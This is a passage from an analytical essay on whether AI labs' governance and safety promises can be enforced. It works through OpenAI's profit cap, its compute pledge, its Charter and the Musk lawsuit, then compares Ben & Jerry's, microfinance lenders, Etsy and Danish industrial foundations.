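The cap may also have started to matter by then. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, and its stake was worth about ten times that in October 2025. Any investor with a single-digit cap and a similar gain would already have reached the limit. A cap far above the likely return costs investors little, which is probably why the first investors accepted it so readily.

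OpenAI removed its profit cap in the October 2025 restructuring, after reaching an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In a letter to employees that May, Altman had written that a capped structure made sense when it looked as if a single AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. This argument has some merit, since competition limits what any one company can take, and the cap mattered most if one company took nearly everything. But it does not explain why OpenAI needed to remove a limit that, on this view, it was unlikely to reach.

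The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the new company's shares in place of the excess profits. Which arrangement is better for the public depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for simplicity, that investors and employees could have taken a total of $300 billion before reaching their caps, and that the nonprofit would have received only what was left.

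| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a quarter of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $50 billion |
| $400 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $250 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

The shares are the safer asset, and a foundation that wants to spend money soon might well prefer them. But the founders designed the cap for the bottom rows, where AI makes its owners wealthier than any company has ever been. Investors now gain from every additional dollar, which is the incentive the cap was meant to remove. Two months after the restructuring, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment.

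The Foundation still controls the company, although *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year later, reported that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board.

### Computing power for safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on superalignment, the problem of keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Nobody outside the company was a party to this promise, so OpenAI's leaders could go back on it without outside agreement by turning down the team's requests for computing power.

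*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that they did so repeatedly, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work. Quartz, summarising the report, wrote that the team never came close to receiving 20%, and that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. A later investigation by *The New Yorker* put the amount at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI has not published its own figures, so these accounts depend on insiders, some of whom may have left on bad terms, but the accounts agree with one another.

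One of Kahn's sources complained that nobody had settled whether the team should get 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, used 100 units in the following year, and then doubled its use every year. A fifth of the secured amount is 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. OpenAI would have kept its promise on this reading, but the team's share of the company's computing would have fallen from 5% in the first year to 0.6% in the fourth. A fifth of everything the company used each year would come to 300 units over the four years, 15 times as much.

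Keeping the pledge also meant giving up other uses of computing power, which OpenAI had to buy with the money it raised. Chips used by the superalignment team could not train the next model or serve customers. Microsoft had put in more than $13 billion by 2024, and OpenAI still needed more. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, less than one year into the four-year pledge. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved its work into other research groups. OpenAI did not announce that it was withdrawing the pledge, but the team that was supposed to receive the computing power no longer existed.

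Sutskever and Leike were best placed to insist on the promise, since they knew what the team was receiving and were senior enough to complain. But they could not make OpenAI deliver, and their remaining option was to leave. Employees may be able to tell when a promise has been broken, but without a right to what was promised, they have little leverage beyond leaving.

### The promise to step aside

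The OpenAI Charter, first published in April 2018, contains OpenAI's oldest and most demanding promise. It warns that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the Charter says, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

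The Charter's wording left OpenAI to decide whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously, and was both close to AGI and ahead. The promise therefore did not apply as long as OpenAI believed it was in the lead. It also had no other party, because the rival it was meant to help did not yet exist.

In 2018 OpenAI was a small research nonprofit and would have given up very little by keeping its commitment to stop competing. A year later its new company had only about 100 people, and its leaders said they were willing to merge with another organisation even if investors received nothing. By October 2025 OpenAI had contracted to buy $250 billion of cloud services, and Microsoft held a $135 billion stake in it. If OpenAI stopped competing now, it would probably be unable to meet its contracts.

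In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five ideas in April 2026 to guide OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) compared them with the Charter and found no mention of stepping aside. The closest statement is that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is a prediction, and no particular event obliges the company to act on it.

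The new principles contain a reason for abandoning the old promise. Altman argues that a handful of companies should not control superintelligence, and power would become more concentrated if OpenAI gave its resources to its strongest rival. The Charter's clause also suits a world with one safe project in the lead better than a world with several developers a few months apart, where another developer would take OpenAI's place in the race if OpenAI dropped out to help a rival. These are serious objections, and OpenAI could have made them openly. Altman promised in the same document to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not mention the Charter or say what had happened to its most distinctive commitment.

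The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, with the clause intact. By then OpenAI (2026) had published a policy agenda that described its work as guided by the five principles. On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards for the industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They also wrote that from a commercial perspective "competition drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power.

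OpenAI has neither repealed the clause nor used it, and could still invoke it. But the company's current account of its principles leaves the clause out, its leaders now describe competition as a protection, and the rival that would benefit has no contract to enforce. One of OpenAI's co-founders has gone to court over whether anyone else can hold the company to what it said when it was a small nonprofit.

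## Musk v. OpenAI and the question of who may enforce a promise

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, lost his lawsuit against the company. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person federal jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims. Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found a claim late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a nonprofit.

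Musk said within hours that he would appeal. A party usually has to wait until the judge has decided the whole case, and Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still open, so he asked Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment that would let him appeal sooner. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account based on court filings up to August 2026, reports that she had not granted one and that he had not filed a notice of appeal. On 26 November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* describes the appeal that made headlines over the summer, which is in a separate case about trade secrets.

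### What Musk claimed

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which requires whoever holds the money to use it for a stated charitable purpose. He said he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and stay a nonprofit. He also sued for unjust enrichment and fraud, and accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI break its duties. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reported that he wanted the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its own nonprofit arm, remove Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and undo the 2025 restructuring.

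OpenAI answered that the donations came with no commitment to stay a nonprofit. It said that Musk had pushed for a for-profit arm himself, left when he could not control it, and sued only after starting a competitor. Two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, which had by then generated around $200 billion for the nonprofit. If that figure is roughly right, the charity may have ended up with several thousand times what Musk gave it, even if it broke its promise. That doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept its word, but it makes Musk's description of what happened as "stealing a charity" harder to accept without argument.

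The most damaging evidence came from Brockman's private notes. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit, and Altman and Brockman reassured him. That November, Brockman wrote that if they converted three months later, "then it was a lie". Under California law, a promise made with no intention of keeping it is a false statement of fact and can be fraud. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the notes could be read as evidence of such a promise. The jury did not decide whether there had been one, because its verdict form dealt with the trust and unjust enrichment claims.

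Fraud law of this kind does little about time inconsistency. The government in Kydland and Prescott's model sincerely wants low inflation when it promises it. Likewise, a lab that sincerely promises to pause, and three years later finds the pause too expensive, has not lied. To win a fraud case, a plaintiff has to show what the lab's leaders privately intended when they made the promise, and few executives keep notes as candid as Brockman's.

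### Musk's right to sue, and the deadline he missed

Before a court considers whether someone broke a promise, the person suing must have standing. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Musk's attempt to stop the restructuring depended on whether his donations had created a trust. Gonzalez Rogers indicated that she would be inclined to block OpenAI's plan if they had, but that otherwise Musk had no standing to object. In October, OpenAI (2025) asked her to reject the trust claim without a trial, arguing that the donations had created no trust and that Musk therefore lacked standing.

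Judge Gonzalez Rogers denied OpenAI's motion for summary judgment in January 2026, in a ruling FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She explained that until 1964, only California's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. The state's supreme court then extended that right to people with a "special interest" in the trust, such as its trustees, partly because one official could not watch every charity. It still excluded the general public because it worried about harassment. Whether donors could sue was uncertain. The older of two standard summaries of trust law excluded them, but the newer one, from 2012, lets them sue, and Gonzalez Rogers followed it. She also cited a 2005 case in which a donor who had paid for a university chair in heart and chest surgery sued when the university failed to fill it properly.

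OpenAI also objected that Musk had sent much of his money through donor-advised funds. These are accounts at firms such as Fidelity, which legally own the money and give it away on the donor's advice. The judge decided that this did not deprive Musk of standing, because otherwise many charitable gifts would lose a possible enforcer.

A gift to a charity can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Musk and OpenAI disagreed about which kind Musk's gift was, and the judge left that question for trial.

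Musk therefore got past the obstacle that stops most people, but lost because he sued too late. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. Musk filed the federal suit in August 2024, so the trust claim was late if he knew, or should have known, of the breach before August 2021. He said he realized what was happening only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. But Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and in September 2020 Musk publicly complained that Microsoft had essentially "captured" OpenAI.

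Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually. He said nobody had told him that it was moving substantially all its intellectual property and staff out of the nonprofit, or that investors could take more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received a share of the remaining profits. Given the 2020 complaint, I find no reason in the record to think the jurors were careless, but his argument describes a real difficulty. If a company departs from a promise in small steps, suing early looks premature, but waiting may mean missing the deadline for challenging the steps that mattered.

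The ruling on standing also has limited force as precedent. It comes from a single trial judge, and no appeals court has reviewed it. Future donors can cite it, but other courts do not have to follow it.

### Why a safety policy is seldom a contract

Musk had paid for the promise he wanted to enforce, unlike most people who rely on a lab's safety policy. In American contract law, a promise generally binds only if the other side gave something in exchange for it, called consideration. A lab that posts a policy on its website receives nothing in particular from the people who read it.

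A promise can also be illusory, meaning that the person making it remains completely free not to perform. An example is "I will deliver on Friday unless I decide otherwise." A policy that a lab can rewrite at any time comes close to this. Even a policy that counts as a contract may offer little protection once its author wants to end it. Pacific Bell, a telephone company, had promised its managers job security as long as its business plan did not materially change. In 2000, in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell*, California's supreme court let the company end the policy without the managers' agreement, because the policy had no fixed term and had been in force for a reasonable time, and the company had given reasonable notice.

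Someone who gave nothing in exchange for a promise may still have a claim under promissory estoppel. A court can enforce the promise if the promisor should have expected people to act on it, someone reasonably did, and only enforcement would avoid injustice. The best candidate is an engineer who turned down a better-paid job because of a lab's pledge to pause. The lab would answer that relying on the pledge was unreasonable because the policy was always open to amendment. A judge would also ask for evidence of a decision that had depended on the pledge, and Karnofsky was surprised by how few people could name one in Anthropic's case. Courts can also limit the remedy, so an engineer who gave up $50,000 might get only that amount, and the lab could still sell the model.

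The remaining way to sue under a contract is as a third-party beneficiary, someone outside the contract whom the signatories meant to benefit. Section 302 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the law that American courts often follow, separates intended beneficiaries, who can sue, from incidental ones, who cannot. If two companies agreed to delay dangerous models, the public would benefit, but a court would probably treat the public as an incidental beneficiary unless the contract showed otherwise. Commercial contracts often state that only the signatories have rights under them.

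Even an intended beneficiary has little protection at first, because section 311 normally lets the signatories change or cancel the promise until the beneficiary has relied on it, sued over it, or accepted it at their request. Microsoft and OpenAI could amend their terms on AGI without anyone else's consent, and few members of the public could have shown that they relied on a contract they had never read.

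Suing before anything goes wrong faces a more basic obstacle. Federal courts hear cases only from people with a concrete injury of their own, and a small increase in everybody's risk rarely qualifies. If an early release added a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that would kill a million Americans, the expected toll would be ten deaths. At $10 million a life, close to the figure US agencies use, that is a $100 million loss. But it comes to only about 30 cents for each of 340 million people, so nobody has a claim worth bringing.

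### The attorneys general and OpenAI

Charity law deals with this problem by letting a state attorney general sue on behalf of the people a charity is meant to serve. In California, the charity itself and its directors and officers can also sue, and the attorney general can authorise a private person to bring a case. The attorney general there has ten years to sue, far longer than Musk had, but the public cannot force the office to act.

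OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its assets in California, so it needed both states to accept the restructuring of October 2025. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, issued a statement that she did not object, on the basis of these commitments:

- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests.
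- The nonprofit keeps a safety committee that can stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one other nonprofit director must not sit on it either.
- The company uses the principles in the OpenAI Charter to carry out its mission.
- The attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

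Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. He said it put safety first and protected the charity's assets, and that OpenAI had committed to staying in California.

The rule on directors goes further than ordinary company law, and the power to stop a release is the closest thing OpenAI has to the crew who tied Ulysses to the mast. The Charter term, also unexpected, gives Delaware at least an argument for holding OpenAI to its promise to step aside for a safer rival, a promise that Altman's 2026 principles leave out. But the phrase "using the principles" is loose enough for OpenAI to claim that it already complies.

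Neither office announced an end date for these commitments or a fixed penalty for breaking them. If OpenAI went back on one, an attorney general would probably have to ask a court to order compliance, replace directors or reverse a transaction. The threat is serious, but it depends on an elected official who has a limited staff and whose successor may care less. An attorney general who has just secured a promise that a very valuable company will stay in the state also has a reason to settle quietly. Schelling saw the same danger of renegotiation in the bet over the house.

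The board committee can act much faster than a court, but it is not very independent. A year later, only two of the nonprofit's directors were not also on the company's board, and Delaware had asked for at least two.

### Stockholders, customers and investors

Several labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, are public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce that balance. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion around the time of the trial, so 2% was about $17 billion. Few stockholders own that much, and those who do stand to gain the most from an early release. Once a company lists on a national exchange, the minimum becomes 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less, so a small pension fund could sue.

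The suit would still probably lose. The law protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgement would have made it. A board that read the safety report, discussed the competition and chose to release would usually meet that standard. The suit is more useful against a board that never looked at the risk.

Consumer law comes closer to treating a published policy as binding. Even without a contract, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. In 2004 it settled with Gateway Learning, the seller of *Hooked on Phonics*. Gateway had promised not to share customers' personal information, but it rented the information out and then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC objected to applying the new policy to information collected under the old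 one. Gateway had to hand over the $4,608 it had made from the rentals.

Private citizens in California used to have more power to sue over a company's public statements. Marc Kasky sued Nike in 1998 over its statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, without claiming that they had harmed him. California's supreme court let the case go ahead, and Nike settled in 2003 for $1.5 million. In 2004 the state's voters limited such suits to people who had lost money or property. To sue an AI lab this way now, a person would need to have bought something because of the lab's promise.

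Competitors can sue over false advertising that costs them sales. Musk's xAI has such a claim pending against OpenAI, alongside the antitrust claims, although Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about the remaining claims.

When a lab lists its shares, investors gain the right to sue over misleading statements that affected the price they paid. Those statements can include claims about safety. After a dam owned by the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people, the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of having misled investors about how safe its dams were, and Vale paid $55.9 million to settle. But courts often treat general statements of good intentions as too vague to mislead anyone. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had deceived investors by promoting its code of ethics while its chief executive was breaking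 it.

Investors must also have lost money. If a lab breaks its safety promise and the share price rises, they have nothing to claim.

### One broken promise, six possible plaintiffs

Suppose an AI lab that is a publicly traded public benefit corporation has promised not to release any model above a capability threshold until an outside tester signs a report. It releases such a model three months early, without the report, and earns an extra $2 billion. Nobody has been hurt so far, and no statute requires the lab to follow its policy.

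| Who | Best claim | Main obstacle | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Deceptive statement | Showing that the promise influenced the purchase and cost them money | A full or partial refund |
| Employee | Promissory estoppel | The policy was open to change | Compensation for what they gave up |
| Rival | False advertising | Tying lost sales to the false statement | Lost profits, and an order to stop the advertising |
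| Member of the public | None yet | No injury of their own | Nothing now, but damages for negligence if the model later injures them |
| Stockholder | PBC suit, or a securities claim | Deference to directors, or no fall in the share price | A court order to the board, or damages for the fall |
| Attorney general | Deceptive statement, or charity law if a nonprofit controls the lab | Has to choose to act | Penalties and refunds, or possibly an order halting sales |

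The customers' claims are small. If a million people pay $20 a month and 1% of them can prove that the promise persuaded them, three months of refunds come to $600,000. The attorney general's claim could be much larger. California allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so a judge who counted every one of a million Californian subscribers could in theory impose $2.5 billion. Judges have wide discretion and would probably set far less. Even at the maximum, the penalty alone would outweigh the $2 billion only if the lab saw more than an 80% chance of paying it.

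The charity route is stronger but covers fewer labs. Anthropic began as a PBC, not a charity, so an attorney general has no founding charitable purpose to enforce against it. OpenAI has one because it began by asking for donations.

Nearly all of these claims also come after the release, when a court can order payment but cannot easily undo what people have already done with the model. A lab that wanted to bind itself could give an outsider the right to sue before a release. Section 311 lets the parties to a contract agree not to change a promise without the beneficiary's consent, so a lab and its largest investor could name an independent safety body as the beneficiary and give up the power to drop the promise on their own. The founders of Ben & Jerry's tried something similar when they sold their company in 2000.

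## Ben & Jerry's and other mission-driven companies

The founders of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's feared mission drift, the gradual replacement of an organisation's founding purpose by commercial aims. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it signed a contract that gave an independent board authority over the company's social mission and named people who could sue Unilever over parts of the contract. The contract is 26 years old, compared with 11 years for OpenAI, and that is long enough to show which clauses last after the founders lose control.

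### What the founders secured

Ben & Jerry's was publicly traded when Unilever bought it in 2000, and according to a common account, its directors had no legal choice but to accept the highest bid. Some legal scholars disagree, because the founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, held shares with extra votes and the company's charitable foundation could vote separately on a merger. If the scholars are right, the company already had defences against a sale, and the people who held them gave them up. Food Online (2000) quoted the founders as saying they would have preferred to stay independent, but that Unilever had signed on "enthusiastically" to their mission.

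The agreement attached to *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (Cohen, 2022) sets up a board of 11 members, seven of whom choose their own successors. Unilever must elect whoever those seven nominate, and can remove one of them only if most of the seven ask in writing. The board has "primary responsibility" for the social mission. It can stop the chief executive from launching a product, approving an advertisement or licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably judges that this would damage the integrity of the brand.

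Unilever kept control of everything else. It hires, pays and dismisses the chief executive after consulting a committee of two directors, and it makes the final decision on the annual business plan.

The agreement also requires donations. CNN (2000) reported that Ben & Jerry's would keep giving 7.5% of its profits to charity, but the signed text requires $1.1 million a year, adjusted for producer prices and the number of gallons sold. If prices had doubled and gallons sold had tripled since 1999, the company would owe $6.6 million. This is a good design, because the sum grows with the business and an owner cannot shrink it by reporting lower profits. But this duty was firm for only ten years. Since then, the company has had to pay only while the foundation's work is "reasonably acceptable" to Unilever. The foundation can also lose its share if one of its trustees disparages the company or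 its management, which discourages the people best placed to complain.

According to Food Online, two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement. Their actual right was much narrower:

| Promise | Who can sue, apart from the companies that signed |
|---|---|
| No large job cuts for two years, a Vermont base for five years, a living wage | The directors Jeffrey Furman and Henry Morgan, acting together |
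| A $5 million fund for socially minded businesses | Furman and Morgan, acting together |
| How directors join and leave the board | Individual directors |
| A single $5 million gift to the foundation | The foundation |
| The board's authority over the mission and the brand | Nobody |
| The yearly donations | Nobody |

The companies cannot change a promise in the first four rows unless whoever can enforce it signs. They needed the consent of Furman and Morgan to revise the terms of the fund in July 2000. Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement on AGI had no such protection against renegotiation. At Ben & Jerry's, however, the protection did not cover the mission, because only Ben & Jerry's could sue over that, and Unilever owned all its shares and chose its chief executive.

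### How the owners got round the board

The contract held for a long time. In 2012 Ben & Jerry's became a certified B Corp, a label the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. In July 2021 it announced it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Several American states sold or restricted their Unilever investments in response, but Unilever acknowledged the board's right to make decisions about the social mission.

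In June 2022 Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business, and the right to use the brand there, to its local distributor, who kept selling in the West Bank. The board's veto over licensing covers actions by the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, but Unilever had made this sale itself. The board sued in July. A plaintiff normally has to show irreparable damage before a court will halt something while a case continues, and the agreement states that a breach would cause such damage. The judge still refused to halt the sale, finding the predicted harm too speculative, and the two sides settled in December.

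The board sued again in November 2024. It accused Unilever of censoring statements about Gaza and Donald Trump, forcing out a sympathetic chief executive, and withholding $4.5 million due under the 2022 settlement (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Unilever denied censoring anyone and said that the chief executive had resigned. The agreement allowed Unilever to dismiss him after a good-faith consultation.

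Greenfield gave up his ceremonial role in September 2025, saying that the independence Unilever had guaranteed was gone, according to Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight, Ben & Jerry's Shows its New Social Activism* (2026). Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* reports that Unilever spun off its ice cream brands that December as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9% stake.

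Magnum then changed the rules on who could be a director, and Anuradha Mittal, who chaired the board, lost her seat. Magnum said its governance changes were in line with the 2000 agreement, Marrow reported. But that agreement calls directors "ineligible" only if they were in office at the time and obstructed or disparaged the sale. Magnum has since called Mittal "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (Claims Journal, 2026). She is suing for defamation and says the companies vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Even if Magnum is right about her conduct, the agreement leaves the removal of directors like her to their fellow directors.

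On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the directors and the foundation had no right to sue on the company's behalf. The directors could still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own right over the missing payments. If his reading stands, the board cannot defend its authority over the mission in court unless the chief executive, whom Magnum appoints, agrees to sue Magnum.

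Days later the company announced three new directors and signalled that it would replace its foundation, according to *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). Cohen says Magnum added the directors improperly, and a company spokesperson says the appointments follow the merger agreement. In October the board had five members instead of eleven, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*. The founders were exploring a sale to the employees, but Magnum would have to agree, and it says the brand is not for sale.

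Magnum had also stopped funding the existing foundation. In July, when the foundation warned that it might not be able to continue, Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing the money (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). By December the foundation was planning to close by the end of the year, and Magnum called the foundation's account a "mischaracterization" (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*). Magnum could keep its word by paying a new foundation, which would not help the existing one.

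It is less clear that the mission itself has drifted. Ben & Jerry's told Food Processing that it had recently taken stands on immigration enforcement, voting rights and refugees, and it launched a flavour linked to a campaign called "Fudge Fascism". The new directors have backgrounds in civil rights, economic equity and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). The brand has more than $1 billion in revenue, and its sales grew by 9% in the first nine months of 2026. Activism is part of what it sells, so an owner interested only in profit would keep much of it. The founders needed the contract to protect stands that would cost the owner money, and the stands that led to court were of this kind.

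### Compartamos and the research on microfinance

Microfinance offers more data, because thousands of organisations have made small loans to poor people and many later became commercial companies. The best-known case is Compartamos, a Mexican lender that began as a nonprofit in 1990 and became a for-profit company in 2000. In April 2007 its owners, who had invested about $6 million, sold about 30% of the shares to the public for roughly $450 million.

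Borrowers were paying around 85% a year in interest, before tax. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel peace prize for his work on microcredit, accused Compartamos of behaving like the moneylenders that microcredit was meant to replace. But the flotation did not cause the high rates, since Compartamos had charged similar rates for years. Nonprofit and public development bodies owned about two-thirds of the company before the sale, so owners without a personal stake in its profits had accepted the rates too.

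It is also not clear that the borrowers were worse off. In a randomised trial published in 2015, Manuela Angelucci, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman compared areas of northern Mexico where Compartamos began lending with areas where it did not. They found modest benefits on average, no transformation in people's lives, and little sign of harm. Compartamos had also grown from about 600,000 borrowers before its flotation to around two million a few years later. This could be called success if the company's purpose was to reach poor borrowers, but it would be drift from its mission if the purpose was cheap credit.

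Researchers usually look for drift in average loan size, because a lender drifting towards richer customers should make larger loans. In 2010, Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm examined data on 379 lenders in 74 countries and found that average loans had not grown across the industry, and that lenders had not moved towards city customers or from group loans to individual ones. Loans did tend to grow where profit per customer rose. An earlier study of 124 lenders in 49 countries, by Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch, found that lenders could make a profit while serving the poor, but faced a trade-off between profit and serving the poorest.

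Average loan size is an imperfect measure of mission drift. If a lender with 1,000 loans of $200 adds 200 loans of $1,000 to better-off customers, its average loan rises to $333, even though it still serves every poor customer it had and may use the larger loans to subsidise them. The measure can also miss drift. Compartamos kept its loans small, so a study of loan size would not detect what Yunus was complaining about. These studies are good evidence that commercial pressure does not always push an organisation away from its original customers, but weaker evidence that it leaves prices and other terms alone.

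### Etsy and the B Corp label

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, became a certified B Corp in 2012 and listed its shares in 2015. B Lab, which certifies B Corps, required them to become public benefit corporations where state law allowed it. Delaware, where Etsy was incorporated, had allowed it since 2013, so Etsy faced a 2017 deadline to convert. That spring, after an activist investor had criticised its spending, the board replaced the chief executive and the company cut more than a fifth of its staff. In November Etsy said it would let the certification lapse instead of converting.

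Unlike the Ben & Jerry's agreement, the B Corp rule was clear, an outside body controlled it, and Etsy could not negotiate its way out. But Etsy stood to lose only the B Corp label. Its share price more than doubled over the following year, so any damage to its reputation was too small to worry investors.

### Companies that foundations own

The strongest evidence that a founder's commitment can last comes from northern Europe's industrial foundations, nonprofits whose main purpose is to preserve a business they own. The founder gives the foundation the shares irrevocably, so heirs cannot sell them and nobody has a personal claim on the profits. In Denmark, the board needs approval from the authorities to change the charter. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* counts more than 1,300 foundations in the country, about 400 of which matter economically because they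 own companies. The best known is the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has about three-quarters of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, treat this kind of ownership as a commitment device in Schelling's sense. They followed 394 Danish companies owned by foundations from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other companies a year:

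| | Owned by foundations | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Closed or lost their independence | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Share of assets paid for with the owners' money, not debt | 52% | 42% |
| Score on an index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |

After adjusting for size, profitability and industry, foundation-owned companies had about 36% lower odds of closing or losing their independence. The difference on the index was tiny. The difference in closures between foundation-owned and family-owned companies was too small to distinguish from chance, so part of the benefit may come simply from having one patient owner.

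The survival figures look the most impressive but are the hardest to interpret. A founder usually gives a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, and Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the gap. It could in principle explain all of it. Suppose a third of all companies reach the age of 20 and 30% of those reach 40, so that 10% of all companies reach 40. If founders set up foundations only for companies that are already 20 years old, 30% of foundation-owned companies will reach 40, even if the foundations make no difference.

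A later review, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), concluded that the model is financially sustainable and that these companies pay well and dismiss staff less often. It also warned that good governance "cannot be taken for granted". Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed in *Corrigendum* (2019), after the 2018 study was published, that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped to fund the project behind it. The funding is a reason to want an independent replication, though it does not make the numbers wrong.

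### Do these cases carry over to AI labs?

Founders who permanently give away a company are unusual. They probably also chose loyal managers, avoided debt and built businesses that did not need quick profits. Their companies might have lasted under another structure, and the same structure might do much less for a founder who adopted it to reassure regulators or recruits. Studying owners who created foundations for unrelated reasons, such as a change in tax law, would be more informative. News coverage skews the evidence in the other direction, because reporters write about Ben & Jerry's when its board goes to court and seldom about a company that keeps its promises.

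An industrial foundation also exists to keep its company alive, and keeping a promise to pause puts a lab's survival at risk. Most of the companies in the Danish study could be patient without losing their place to a rival, but in 2025 Novo Nordisk lost ground to the American company Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss drugs. It replaced its chief executive and cut about 9,000 jobs. Then the foundation, whose chairman thought the board had reacted too slowly, used its votes to install a new board with him as chair. That may have been good stewardship of a drug company, but it suggests that an owner with no personal interest in profit may still want to go faster when the company is falling behind.

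Ben & Jerry's never faced a race like the one between AI labs. When it refused to sell in the West Bank, it gave up a small market without losing the rest of its business to competitors, whereas a lab that stops training models may not catch up. Even so, the board's authority came under serious attack the first time it cost the owner much. AI labs can expect such a challenge sooner and with much more money at stake, as happened at OpenAI when investors made their funding conditional on a new corporate structure.

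The weaknesses in the 2000 contract do not depend on a race, though, and a lab could avoid them. The agreement should have let the board itself sue over the mission, given the foundation a right to its yearly income, and stopped the owner from inventing new qualifications for directors. Anthropic's trust needs the same three protections to keep its power to choose directors.

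## Anthropic's trust and its stock-market listing

Ben & Jerry's directors lost their power over the company when its owner changed the rules on who could be a director. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is better protected, because the company's charter gives it the power to choose directors as the right of a special class of shares. Lawyers call this entrenchment, making a rule harder to change than an ordinary decision. This protection faces a harder test now that Anthropic is listed, because its shareholders can sell as soon as a delay looks expensive.

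### Who votes on what

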